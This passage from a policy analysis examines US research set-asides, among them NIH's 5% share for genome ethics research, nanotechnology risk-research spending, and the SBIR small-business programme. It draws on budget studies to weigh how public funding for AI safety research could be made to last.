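Congress wrote NIH's share into law in June 1993, two years after NIH reached 5% voluntarily. The statute, as published by GovInfo, requires the institute's director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the money Congress appropriates for the institute's general purposes. The director must use that share to review and fund proposals on the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project, including patents. The clause does not mention social issues, although NIH has funded research on them from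 the start.

PolicyRisk's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* reproduces the one exception in full. The minimum does not apply in a year when too few proposals on ethical issues meet NIH's ordinary standards for scientific review and research ethics, so the institute does not have to fund poor work to reach it. But the director must certify the shortage to a committee in each chamber of Congress, which makes it hard to let the share lapse unnoticed.

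The law has no end date and has remained in force since the genome project ended. According to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 287c*, Congress renumbered the section in January 2007, almost four years after the project finished, and kept the 5%.

The share also depends on which budget NHGRI takes the 5% from. It uses its budget for outside research, which is a reasonable reading because the reserved money pays for outside grants, but the choice makes a large difference to the sum. NHGRI's whole appropriation, which also pays for its own laboratories and staff, was $663.2 million in both 2023 and 2024, according to its *Director's Report* (2024). Five per cent of that would be about $33 million, or $10 million more than ELSI received in 2021.

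### How ELSI funding follows the genome budget

ELSI grants came to $1.57 million in fiscal year 1990. By the end of 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million on the programme, an average of about $6 million a year. Annual spending reached $18.9 million in 2016 and about $23 million in 2021, the latest year that Dolan and colleagues cover. The 2021 figure is almost 15 times the 1990 figure before adjusting for inflation. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the same period, so real spending grew about sevenfold.

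ELSI funding grew mostly because the genome budget grew. Raising ELSI's share from 3% to 5% would by itself have increased its funding by two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from NIH applying the percentage to a larger budget. The table compares recent spending with the legal minimum as NHGRI interprets it.

| Fiscal year | Outside research budget, $ million | 5% minimum, $ million | ELSI budget, $ million | ELSI share |
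|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 391 | 19.6 | 21 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 405 | 20.3 | 21 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 430 | 21.5 | 22 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 437 | 21.9 | 23 | 5.3% |

In these four years NHGRI never spent more than about $1.5 million above the minimum that Congress had set. Managers who have met a legal requirement have little reason to take more money from the laboratories that the rest of the budget funds.

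With a fixed share, supporters of ethics research don't have to argue for its funding every year, but the funding automatically rises and falls with the genome research budget. For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration proposed to cut NIH by about 40% and combine many of its institutes, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies. If NHGRI's outside research budget had fallen by 40% from its 2021 level, the ELSI minimum would have dropped from $21.9 million to $13.1 million.

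The need for such research would not necessarily fall at the same rate. It could even rise if public funding declined because companies had taken over the technology, since many more people would then use genetic tests. The arrangement also gives ethics researchers a financial interest in the growth of the science they are supposed to question.

The law protects the grants better than it protects the people who manage them. In May 2026, NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) reported that the institute had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. Outside advisers thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell researchers that it valued ELSI work and still had money for it. The same month, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposed keeping the main grant call open with only minor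 changes, for projects of up to five years. Researchers who doubt the institute's commitment may still decide not to apply. If enough of them don't, the institute could receive too few good proposals, which would allow it to suspend the 5% requirement.

### What the ethics programme achieved

NHGRI has funded more than 600 ELSI projects in 35 years. The most persistent complaint is that they have had little effect on policy.

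At first the programme had a policy arm, a joint working group of NIH and the Department of Energy that advised on grants and ran task forces on insurance and privacy. Critics doubted that this was enough. In 1992 a House committee recommended a separate advisory commission, paid for with some of the ELSI money, because NIH and the department had designed their programmes mainly to support academic research.

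The working group broke up after a dispute over its independence. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed its plan for a book on the genetics of behaviour. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in February 1996 and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but argued that its autonomy was limited because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who took over temporarily, called the 95 to 5 split between science and ethics "absurd" and suggested 50 to 50.

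Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside evaluation. The evaluators concluded in December 1996 that the group's task was too broad for any single body. They recommended a research committee to oversee the grants and a separate committee, under the health secretary, to work on policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned. Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to end a group that would not follow NIH's priorities, or that the evaluation may simply have moved policy work to more suitable committees. They note that few of those committees were truly independent of NIH.

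Later reviews were mixed. A 2000 review credited the programme with widely cited publications and a draft law on genetic privacy, but found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies. It also described some scientists as indifferent or hostile to ELSI research. In 2005, NHGRI's advisers were still asking for better ways to get findings to policymakers.

Andrews reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She is hostile to him, and he may have been joking, but other observers also thought he saw the ethics funding as money worth spending to win political support. Benowitz reported in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that the Stanford geneticist Paul Billings thought ELSI had not done enough to create rules for genetic testing.

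The programme's defenders can point to concrete outcomes. Even in the 1990s, Hoke, in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*, described its influence on decision-makers as rising. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to several changes:

- a 1996 health insurance law under which a genetic predisposition does not by itself count as a pre-existing condition
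- the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how employers and health insurers may use genetic information
- the Supreme Court's ruling against the company Myriad Genetics over patents on human genes

The link is easiest to trace in the Myriad case, because ELSI findings informed a federal advisory report that became part of the evidence. The two laws had many supporters and many causes, so it is hard to know whether they would have passed without the programme. Dolan and colleagues also have a stake in the programme, since NHGRI funds the Stanford centre where at least one of them worked.

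They also reply, more generally, that a research programme should not have to show a direct effect on policy. Before ELSI, officials had almost no research to use on the social effects of a new technology. The programme created a field and trained people to work in it, spending about $4 million on training in 2020. Other countries copied the practice of reserving a share of a programme's budget for such research. In 2001 the Dutch government set aside 4% of its €189 million genomics programme for social and ethical research, and several Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have reserved between 2% and 5%.

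The reply is fair on this point, because Congress gave the programme money for research but no power to make rules. The choice of projects is harder to defend, because NHGRI wants doctors and patients to adopt genetic medicine and also decides which ethics proposals to fund. Dolan and colleagues suspect that a fresh review might find gaps in work that is critical of genome science, which the guaranteed 5% does not prevent.

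### A duty to study nanotechnology's risks

Nanotechnology deals with materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, a scale at which familiar substances can behave differently. Silver particles of this size kill bacteria in wound dressings, but they might also kill the microbes that break down sewage. Some carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres, so scientists worry about workers inhaling them. American agencies call the study of such dangers environmental, health and safety research, or EHS.

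The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required the National Nanotechnology Initiative to include research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns. It also required regular reviews by outside experts and an annual report that breaks down spending by category. It did not set a minimum sum or share for risk research. The law authorized funding for the agencies only through 2008, but Congress has continued to fund the work.

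No single office controls the nanotechnology budget. Each agency settles its own spending with the White House budget office and Congress, and officials add up the results afterwards. The total for environmental, health and safety (EHS) research may therefore not reflect any decision about how much to spend overall.

### Spending from 2006 to 2026

The first five rows of the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011), and the last three come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

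| Fiscal year | Risk research, $ million | Share of nanotechnology budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 91.6 | 5.1% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimate | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026, request | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The 2009 figure leaves out $12 million from a one-off stimulus. The figures from 2024 onwards are for a category called responsible development, which may include more than environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, so the fall since 2010 could be larger than it looks. There are no figures between 2010 and 2024 to show when spending peaked. For 2011, Barack Obama requested $116.9 million, or 6.6% of the nanotechnology budget.

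Between 2006 and 2010, spending on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research grew by more than 140%, while the National Nanotechnology Initiative as a whole grew by about a third. No law required agencies to increase EHS spending. Outside reviewers, environmental groups and some members of Congress were calling for more research, and their pressure probably explains much of the growth.

By 2024 spending on this research had fallen by 41% in cash terms. Prices had risen by more than 40%, so its purchasing power had fallen by almost 60%. Total nanotechnology spending was 26% higher in cash than in 2010, so a shrinking overall budget does not explain the fall. Some of the fall may be justified, since scientists had answered some of the early questions about common materials, but the number of products in use had also grown.

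Donald Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut funding for nanotechnology research by 32% from the previous year's estimate, and funding for responsible development by 68%. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024 and would have received nothing for it. Presidential advisers had concluded in 2005 and 2008 that workers who make or handle nanomaterials faced the greatest exposure. Actual spending in 2026 is probably higher than the request, because Congress rejected some of Trump's largest proposed science cuts.

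Small allocations were especially easy to lose. In 2010 the advisers welcomed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's first funding specifically for nanotechnology and hoped it would last for several years. By 2024 the commission was spending $50,000 on nanotechnology, and it estimated that it would spend nothing in 2025.

### Three counts of the same year's research

In the mid-2000s, officials and their critics disagreed about how much risk research the government was funding. The main critic was the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a joint venture of the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Wilson Center, a research institute chartered by Congress.

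The project first published an inventory of federal research in 2005. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research* (2005) reported that the inventory contained 161 risk-related projects, but only two were highly relevant to diseases that might follow long-term exposure, and together they cost $0.2 million. In a 2006 Pew report, Andrew Maynard, the project's chief scientist, estimated spending on all highly relevant research at about $11 million in 2005, or 1% of the nanotechnology budget. Under a broader definition, the figure was about $30 million.

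The dispute then moved to fiscal year 2006, for which there are three estimates.

| Who counted | What they counted | $ million | Share of nanotechnology budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, annual budget report | Projects whose main purpose was to study risks, as each agency judged it | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| Government, special request in 2007 | Work in any of five areas that risk research needs, including measuring instruments | 67 | About 5% |
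| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, 2008 | Projects that it graded as highly relevant to risks | 13 | About 1% |

*Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, reports that 62 studies listed in the U.S. government's February 2008 research strategy were highly relevant to possible hazards and together cost about $13 million a year. The project's staff graded every study on the list as highly relevant, substantially relevant, somewhat relevant or marginal. The government had not published a budget for each study, so they looked for the sums in public records.

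Which country was ahead also depended on the definition. The White House science adviser, John Marburger, maintained that the United States led the world in research on nanotechnology's health and safety. Counting only studies primarily about risks, the project estimated that European countries had spent nearly $24 million and the United States $13 million.

Most of the disagreement was over research with more than one use. Measuring instruments and methods made up $27 million of the government's wider count, the largest of its five categories. This work helps with safety, because researchers can't study how a particle damages a lung unless they can detect the particle. But manufacturers can use the same instruments to improve their products, and the agency might have funded the work even if nobody had worried about risks. The two categories closest to protecting people in practice, measuring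 exposure and managing risks, together received only about $4 million.

A council of presidential advisers sided with the government in 2008. It argued that agencies often cannot separate research on a material's risks from research on its uses, and that detailed reporting might even get in the way. David Rejeski, the project's director, disagreed in *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008), his response to the government's research strategy that February. He called the wider count inflated and warned that it would confuse anyone trying to plan the research.

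Two bodies with less at stake criticised the official figures. In *Accuracy of Data on Federally Funded Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2008), GAO concluded that agencies could report this research more accurately and needed better guidance. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that officials had overstated the funding aimed specifically at risks.

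Both the project and the government had reasons to prefer their own numbers. The project was campaigning for more money, so a low figure helped its case, while officials wanted to show that the existing programme was adequate. The project's narrow count is more useful for deciding whether anyone was studying a particular danger, because a factory cannot choose masks from general knowledge about nanomaterials. The wider count is better for judging what scientists could draw on. However, even the government's original $37.7 million was less than 3% of the nanotechnology budget, so the project's criticism did not depend entirely on its own grading.

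### The failed proposal for a 10% minimum

The low figures led to several proposals for more funding. Maynard asked for at least $100 million over two years, according to the Wilson Center's *Nanotech Safety Needs Specific Government Risk Research Strategy and Funding*. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, wanted at least $100 million in federal EHS funding. In 2008 Bart Gordon, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, instead circulated a draft bill that would have reserved at least 10% of the nanotechnology budget for EHS, or about $150 million a year.

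The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, thought 10% was a reasonable estimate of what the safety research would cost, but it wanted a research plan to determine the actual sums and wanted agencies to have different shares. Companies had their own reasons to support this research. In a 2006 survey, almost two-thirds of business leaders in the field believed that the risks of exposure were unknown. A single accident could also have frightened customers away from unrelated products.

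The presidential advisers objected to any "arbitrary percentages or funding figures" and wanted scientific priorities to determine spending. Floyd Kvamme, one of their chairmen, warned that a very rapid increase in funding would not produce a proportional increase in good research. This was a serious objection to raising the share from about 3% to 10% in one year, but Congress could have addressed it by raising the share in steps, as NIH had done for ethics research.

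Officials also resisted putting one office in charge of the money. Clayton Teague, who ran the initiative's coordination office, argued that agencies would stop paying for risk research if they thought it was another agency's job. Maynard answered that someone could set priorities and direct money without taking the work away from the agencies.

The House voted 407 to 6 in 2008 for a bill to update the nanotechnology law, but the Senate did not act on it. Congress never enacted a 10% minimum for environmental, health and safety research. If a 10% minimum had applied in 2010, agencies would have needed to spend $178 million on this research, nearly twice what they reported.

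### A reserved share compared with an annual choice

Agencies choose each year how much of their nanotechnology spending goes to EHS, and the share can vary considerably. In 2010 it was slightly more than 5%, about the share that genome ethics receives. If agencies had kept to 5% in 2024, they would have spent $112 million, roughly double the actual sum. A fixed share would have limited the EHS cut that Trump proposed for 2026 to 32%, the same cut he proposed for nanotechnology as a whole.

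Setting the budget each year allows faster growth when a danger becomes urgent. Funding for environmental, health and safety research on nanotechnology more than doubled in four years, whereas the share that the National Human Genome Research Institute spends on ethics research has stayed close to 5%, whatever questions genetics has raised. The institute's managers were free to exceed their required minimum, but they rarely did so by much.

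The two programmes differ in too many ways for the 1993 law to explain the whole contrast. NIH had reached 5% before Congress required it, which suggests that the agency already wanted to fund ethics. It also had a dedicated ELSI programme with its own grant calls and staff, who could always defend the money. Nanotechnology's risk research was spread across many agencies, each with other priorities.

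The Department of Energy is a closer comparison, because it worked on the same genome project and reserved 3% for ELSI although no statute required it to. It had spent $18.2 million on ELSI by the end of 1999 and later closed its programme, while NIH's continued. NIH's programme may have lasted because the law required it. But the department had only one person running its programme in 2000, and it may have lost interest in the subject once scientists had finished sequencing the genome.

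A reserved share also gives agencies a reason to broaden the definition of risk research. In 2006 they could have raised nanotechnology's EHS share from 2.8% to about 5% by adopting the wider count, without spending more on safety. ELSI is less open to this because its grants go through a separate competition, although NHGRI still decides which proposals belong there. A reserved nanotechnology share would have been spread over some 20 agencies, so someone outside them would have had to check each year which projects counted.

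## The US small-business research programme: a pilot that became a legal set-aside

In 1977 NSF started a small grant competition for technology companies. Five years later Congress required every agency with a large outside research budget to run a similar one and reserve a fixed percentage of that budget for it. The resulting Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme was giving out more than $3 billion a year by 2019, according to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank. Congress had already begun reserving money for small firms before the pilot existed, so the pilot seems to have mattered mostly as a design that other agencies could copy, although NSF credits its success for the law.

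### A reserved share before the pilot

In the mid-1970s small companies received about 3.5% of federal research money. Arthur Obermayer, who ran a research company in Massachusetts, told his senator, Edward Kennedy, that only a law would raise that share. Kennedy then had a sentence added to NSF's budget requiring the agency to spend 7.5% of one applied research programme on small firms. That was about 1% of NSF's whole budget, according to a profile of Obermayer by Inknowvation (1997). Congress later raised the 7.5% requirement to 12.5%.

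NSF therefore had to spend the money on small firms. Roland Tibbetts, an NSF manager who had been vice-president of two small technology companies, designed a competition to attract good proposals. The first round drew 329 proposals, and NSF funded 42 of them with up to $25,000 each, for a total of at most $1.05 million. It then gave 21 larger grants, which at about $250,000 each would have cost roughly $5 million. The official *Birth and History of the SBIR Program* dates both sets of awards to 1977, but Obermayer's company, which won two of each, received its larger grants in 1978.

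Some of the scientists NSF usually funded opposed the pilot. Obermayer and Milton Stewart, a government official who spoke for small firms, met the White House budget director in 1977 and 1978 to stop NSF from ending it.

### What the campaigners could show Congress

The main evidence for a wider law was about small firms in general. At joint hearings in August 1978, published as U.S. Congress' *Small Business and Innovation* (1978), members cited a study of major innovations between 1953 and 1973. It found that firms with up to 1,000 employees had produced about four times as many innovations per research dollar as medium-sized firms, and 24 times as many as large ones. Members asked why small firms received so little federal money. The study could not show that grants would make these firms more inventive.

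In his speech introducing a bill in May 1979, Kennedy called the pilot's first results "very encouraging", citing the number of firms that had responded and the quality of their research (Kennedy, 1979, *Small Business Innovation Research Act*). He could not say much about products, because the firms with larger grants had held them for only a year or so.

The pilot's most famous successes, the software companies Symantec and Ingres, came too late to help him. Tibbetts's *The Small Business Innovation Research Program and NSF SBIR Commercialization Results* dates the grants behind them to 1979 and 1981, although the official history lists the companies among the 1977 winners. Both first raised venture capital in 1982, the year the law passed.

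The pilot's design had more influence than its results. Kennedy's bill copied the NSF programme, and NASA lawyers concluded that a later House bill was also based on the programme. Obermayer and his wife, Judith, persuaded most delegates at a 1980 White House conference on small business to support the idea, then set up an association to lobby for it. The Senate passed its version 90–0 in December 1981.

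### Universities, the Pentagon and a trade group

The House bill would have reserved 3% of agencies' research budgets for small businesses, after three years at lower rates. It provided no new money, so agencies would have had to take the money from other research. Several House committees objected, and the American Electronics Association, which also opposed the bill, collected their arguments in *Selected Excerpts from House Committee Reports on H.R. 4326*.

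Universities feared losing grants. Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, testified for a group of leading universities that the research the government normally funded had "almost no overlap" with what inventive small firms did. If he was right, small firms could not replace the university research the bill displaced. The committee responsible for health policy estimated that the bill would take $120 million from the National Institutes of Health, almost a quarter of what the agency committed to new research projects each year.

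The Armed Services Committee showed that the effect of a percentage set-aside depends on the budget it applies to. The bill would have set aside 3 per cent of the Pentagon's $24.2 billion research request, or $726 million. But most of that request was for the final engineering and testing of weapons, which offered little scope for innovative research by small firms. The Pentagon spent only about $2.8 billion on early-stage research by outsiders, and the set-aside would have taken 26 per cent of that.

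The House science committee doubted the evidence, noting that NSF's programme was still experimental and cost only $5 million a year, and that nobody knew whether enough capable small firms existed to spend far more. It proposed 1%, with Congress reviewing the sums through its normal budget process. The pilot's small size had made it easy to start but also gave opponents a reason to resist rapid expansion.

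Edwin Zschau, a company president, made a different objection. He argued that tax cuts since 1978 had made private capital plentiful and that government grants might crowd it out. The bill's supporters were still citing a study of job growth in new technology companies that he had given Congress in 1978.

The House debated the bill for two days, and Ronald Reagan signed it in July 1982. Congress settled on a rate of 1.25% for small firms, much closer to the science committee's figure than to 3%, but kept it mandatory.

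### From 0.2% to 3.2%

The rule covers agencies whose external research budget, which excludes work by their own staff, is above $100 million a year. Each agency's minimum is the required percentage of that budget. For example, if an agency spends $2.5 billion on research, including $500 million in its own laboratories, the percentage applies to the other $2 billion.

| Law | Fiscal year | Required share for most agencies | Minimum for this agency, $ million |
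|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1983 | 0.2% | 4 |
| 1982 | 1986 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 1992 | 1997 | 2.5% | 50 |
| 2011 | 2017 | 3.2% | 64 |

Agencies mostly did as the law required. GAO's *Implementation of the Small Business Innovation Development Act of 1982* (1986) found that 11 of the 12 agencies covered had programmes by the end of fiscal year 1984. The twelfth started one soon afterwards.

The early set-aside rates were low enough for agencies to learn how to run the competitions. Many firms also applied. By the late 1990s they had submitted more than 250,000 proposals, and reviewers had recommended far more of them than agencies could fund.

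Results probably had more influence on the 1992 increase than on the original law. By then Congress had almost ten years of records and two largely favourable reviews by GAO. The *Small Business Research and Development Enhancement Act of 1992* describes the programme as a success in its opening findings. Thousands of companies had also won awards and had a reason to lobby for more.

The programme's budget passed $1 billion in 1997, and NSF's part of it reached about $50 million, ten times the cost of the pilot in the early 1980s. In 2014, 11 agencies committed $1.9 billion to 4,792 awards, according to the National Academies. The programme clearly grew, even after inflation, but the law took the money from existing research budgets, which left agencies with less to spend on everyone other than small firms.

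### A small grant before a larger one

Tibbetts designed the awards in three phases, which agencies still use. In Phase I, a firm spends about six months finding out whether an idea is technically feasible. Phase II pays for about two years of development, usually as far as a prototype. Originally, only firms that had finished Phase I could apply for it. In Phase III, the firm turns the prototype into a product with private money, or with government money if an agency wants to buy it.

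In the 1990s, NSF funded one in seven or eight Phase I proposals and about one in three Phase II proposals. At the time, agencies could pay up to $100,000 for Phase I and $750,000 for Phase II. At those rates, an agency that received 1,000 Phase I proposals would give about 130 firms up to $13 million in total, then about 43 of them up to $32 million more. Promising both grants to all 130 firms at the start would cost up to $110 million.

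In 1998, NSF began offering firms extra money towards the end of Phase II if they raised $2 from other sources for each $1 from NSF (the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the SBIR Program at the National Science Foundation* (2008)). NSF approved every application that met this condition, so outside investors largely decided which firms received the money.

### What the first and second grants achieved

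Tibbetts interviewed 50 successful NSF grantees in 1996. They attributed $9.1 billion in sales directly or indirectly to their grants, and 45 called the grants critical to their growth or survival. He chose companies that had done well, so the figures are not evidence of how a typical grantee fared. The returns are also very uneven. The National Academies found that only 3–4% of projects earned more than $5 million.

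The economist Sabrina Howell made a fairer test with records from the Department of Energy, whose officials ranked the applicants in each competition. She compared firms just above the funding line, which received a grant, with firms just below it, which did not. Their proposals were of nearly the same quality, so a large difference in how the firms did afterwards was probably due to the grant. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect, since the best proposals were more likely to succeed anyway.

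*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the study, found that a Phase I grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also found large increases in patents and revenue, especially among firms that had trouble raising money. It found little sign that investors treated the award as evidence of a firm's quality. The money itself seems to have helped by letting firms build and test their ideas.

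Phase II grants were several times larger, but their only measurable effect was a small rise in patents, weighted by citations. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and that those that did tended to be weaker. Firms that had already found investors probably had less reason to apply. The result supports spending more on first grants, at least where private investors are ready to fund firms afterwards.

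Howell also found that the first grants did not, on average, crowd out private investment. This answers Zschau's objection for energy companies, but the result could differ in a field with more venture capital.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured how the same department's grants affected those who did not receive them. They compared states that add their own money to a firm's federal grant with states that do not, which let them separate the effect of extra money from the quality of the technology. For every patent by a grant recipient, others who benefited from the research produced about three more. Howell's figures cover only the recipients, so they may understate the programme's value. Myers and Lanahan did not test whether Phase II was worth its cost.

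### When the law ran out

Congress has to renew SBIR every few years, whereas the genome programme's reserved share for ethics has no end date. SBIR was due to end in September 2008, but Congress kept it going with short extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Program* (2012). Congress did not agree on a long renewal until December 2011.

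The programme's legal authority expired again on 30 September 2025, this time without an extension. Agencies across the government stopped making new awards for more than six months, according to Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*. Many lapsed authorizations don't stop spending, but this one did because the expired provisions gave agencies the authority to run the competitions.

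The stoppage was probably hardest on firms that had just finished Phase I. A company with a few employees may be unable to keep them for half a year while it waits to apply for Phase II.

On 13 April 2026, Donald Trump signed a renewal of the programme that lasts until September 2031. Agencies may use leftover 2026 money in 2027, so the lapse delayed much of the spending without necessarily cancelling it. The Air Force's research laboratory was making awards again by late June, according to *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026).

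The new law responds to several complaints about the programme. Critics accuse some firms, known as "SBIR mills", of living on repeated grants while selling very little, and from fiscal year 2027 agencies must limit how many proposals a company can submit. Agencies must also check applicants more closely for foreign ties. After Phase II, the largest agencies can award up to $30 million to previous winners that match the full amount with new money from other sources.

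By 2026 the programme had given more than $81 billion to over 34,000 small businesses, according to the Small Business Administration's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026). Few research programmes have so many past and present recipients to defend them. Their support helped to restore the programme, but it did not prevent its authorisation from lapsing.

### Research without a customer

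SBIR is a weaker guide to funding AI safety research than its size suggests, because its grants are meant to lead to something people will buy. After Phase II, funding is supposed to come from investors or a government customer. A company might sell software for testing AI models, but nobody is likely to buy a proof that a common training method is unsafe. Researchers working on such proofs will need public or charitable money for as long as their work continues.

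Howell's measures would also leave out much of what AI safety research is meant to achieve. A study showing that a popular safeguard fails could prevent serious harm without earning revenue, attracting investors or producing a patent. Her weak results for second grants are of little use in judging fields that have no private investors to take over the funding.

The House science committee saw the same difference in 1982. It feared that SBIR would take money from basic research, which companies tend to neglect. Much AI safety research is closer to that basic research than to the work of SBIR's winners.

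Staged grants could still work in this field, since many safety ideas are cheap to test at first. The funder would need another way to choose who gets the next grant, such as asking an independent team to repeat the result or try to break the method. Public testing bodies like CAISI could also buy some tools, but they would mostly want tools for their own evaluations, so theoretical work would still depend on ordinary grants.

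## What budget studies say about small programmes and legal mandates

Political scientists and economists have studied how governments set budgets across many programmes at once. Their results are a useful check on case histories.

### Last year's sum as the starting point

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky looked for simple rules behind the budgets of 56 American civilian agencies between 1947 and 1963. *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966) sets out the simplest rule in two steps. The agency asks for last year's appropriation multiplied by a nearly constant number, and Congress grants a nearly constant fraction of what it asks for:

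- request this year = b × appropriation last year
- appropriation this year = a × request this year

Together, these equations make this year's appropriation equal to a × b × last year's. Each also has an error term for events the rule does not cover.

Suppose a $10 million programme requests 10% more each year than it received the year before, and Congress grants 95% of each request. Its budget is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 each year, so it receives $10.45 million in its second year. The table compares it with a programme that starts at $30 million under the same rule, assuming prices rise 3% a year.

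| $ million | Starts at 10, cash | Starts at 10, first-year prices | Starts at 30, cash | Starts at 30, first-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 15.5 | 11.6 | 46.6 | 34.7 |
| After 20 years | 24.1 | 13.4 | 72.4 | 40.1 |

Under this rule, the smaller programme never catches up and would need more than 50 years to reach $100 million in cash. The rule also cannot explain how a programme begins, because any multiple of zero is zero.

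The equations fitted most agencies well, but this is weak evidence for them because almost any budget is close to the previous year's. The multipliers also changed at certain points, many of them after Dwight Eisenhower replaced Harry Truman in 1953. Natchez and Bupp (1973), in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process*, found that individual programmes within the Atomic Energy Commission rose and fell while the agency's total changed much less. A small safety programme is like those individual programmes, so the equations are a better guide to NIST's budget than to CAISI's.

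### Long stability and rare jumps

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, studied yearly changes in American federal spending since 1947, adjusted for inflation. They found far more tiny changes than a bell curve has, fewer moderate ones, and many more very large increases and cuts. The changes would form a bell curve if many small, unrelated influences decided budgets.

Budget researchers argue that politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so most budgets carry over from year to year by habit, even when conditions have changed. Rules that require several committees and two chambers to agree make change harder still. Pressure builds until an event or a new government forces the subject onto the agenda, and then the budget changes by a large amount at once.

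One such jump can matter more than decades of ordinary growth. A $10 million programme that grows by 3% a year reaches $18 million after 20 years. If it instead triples in one of those years, it reaches $53 million.

The British AI Security Institute's budget fits this pattern, with a plan for four flat years and then an extra £120 million after a summer of AI incidents. But Jones and Baumgartner's categories are much larger than a single research programme. Their theory also does not predict whether a jump will be upwards or when it will come, and supporters of a small programme could wait 20 years for one.

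### How programmes end

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tests whether government programmes last for ever, as many people assume, using the histories of federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. It separates programmes that ended from those that Congress reorganised, and tracks how much money the survivors received. It concludes that endings and reorganisations were both common and that funding often changed significantly.

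They mainly wanted to know when this happens. They compared the party make-up of the Congress that created a programme with that of each later Congress, and studied whether the difference affected the programme's risk of ending in a given year. A later Congress was most likely to close, transform or cut a programme when its party make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that created the programme.

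Even a modest yearly risk of closure adds up. If a programme had a 5% chance of ending each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10% a year, it would have about a 35% chance. Both yearly rates are invented for illustration.

Support from only one party gives a small safety programme little protection. The bills to put CAISI into law have sponsors from both parties, which may protect the centre more than any particular clause in the bills. The study is a less exact guide to very small programmes, because some exist only as an agency's decision within a larger account and may never appear in a list of programmes that Congress enacted. A count of endings can also include programmes that finished on schedule, as NSF's safety grants did.

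Whole agencies may follow a different pattern. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned something about it, because closing one is costly and hard to undo. The risk of closure should therefore be low at first, rise as evidence comes in, and fall again for agencies that politicians have judged worth keeping. If they are right, surviving the first two or three years does not show that an institute is safe from closure. Because closure is costly, their model also predicts that politicians will close fewer agencies when money is short.

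### Whether authorization secures money

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) is the latest count of how often Congress funds programmes after their authorizations have expired. The equivalent for 2024 is the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*.

| Fiscal year | Authorizations already expired | Of which linked to money for that year | Sum, $ billion |
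|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | 516 |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | 494 |

In 2026, Congress spent almost half a trillion dollars on programmes whose authorizations of funding had lapsed. The Congressional Budget Office could not link any 2026 money to 935 of the expired authorizations, or 65%. The office warns that some of these programmes may draw on money it did not identify, and Congress may never have funded others, so the 935 had not necessarily closed. These figures are good evidence that a programme can continue after its authorization lapses, but measuring how much a lapse raises the risk of closure would require comparing similar programmes with and without a current authorization.

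The Congressional Budget Office counts only laws in which legislators suggest a funding level to the appropriations committees. It leaves out laws that give an agency its powers, such as the one whose lapse stopped the small-business research programme in 2025.

### ARPA-E: a law two years before the money

ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, is a good test because its authorization and its funding changed independently of each other. Congress created it in August 2007, in the America COMPETES Act, to pay for energy research too risky for companies to fund.

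Congress provided no money for 2008, although the act authorized $300 million. George W. Bush requested none for 2009 and took no steps to open the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*. In early 2009, with Barack Obama in office and the economy in recession, Congress gave the agency $15 million through regular appropriations and $400 million through the economic stimulus act.

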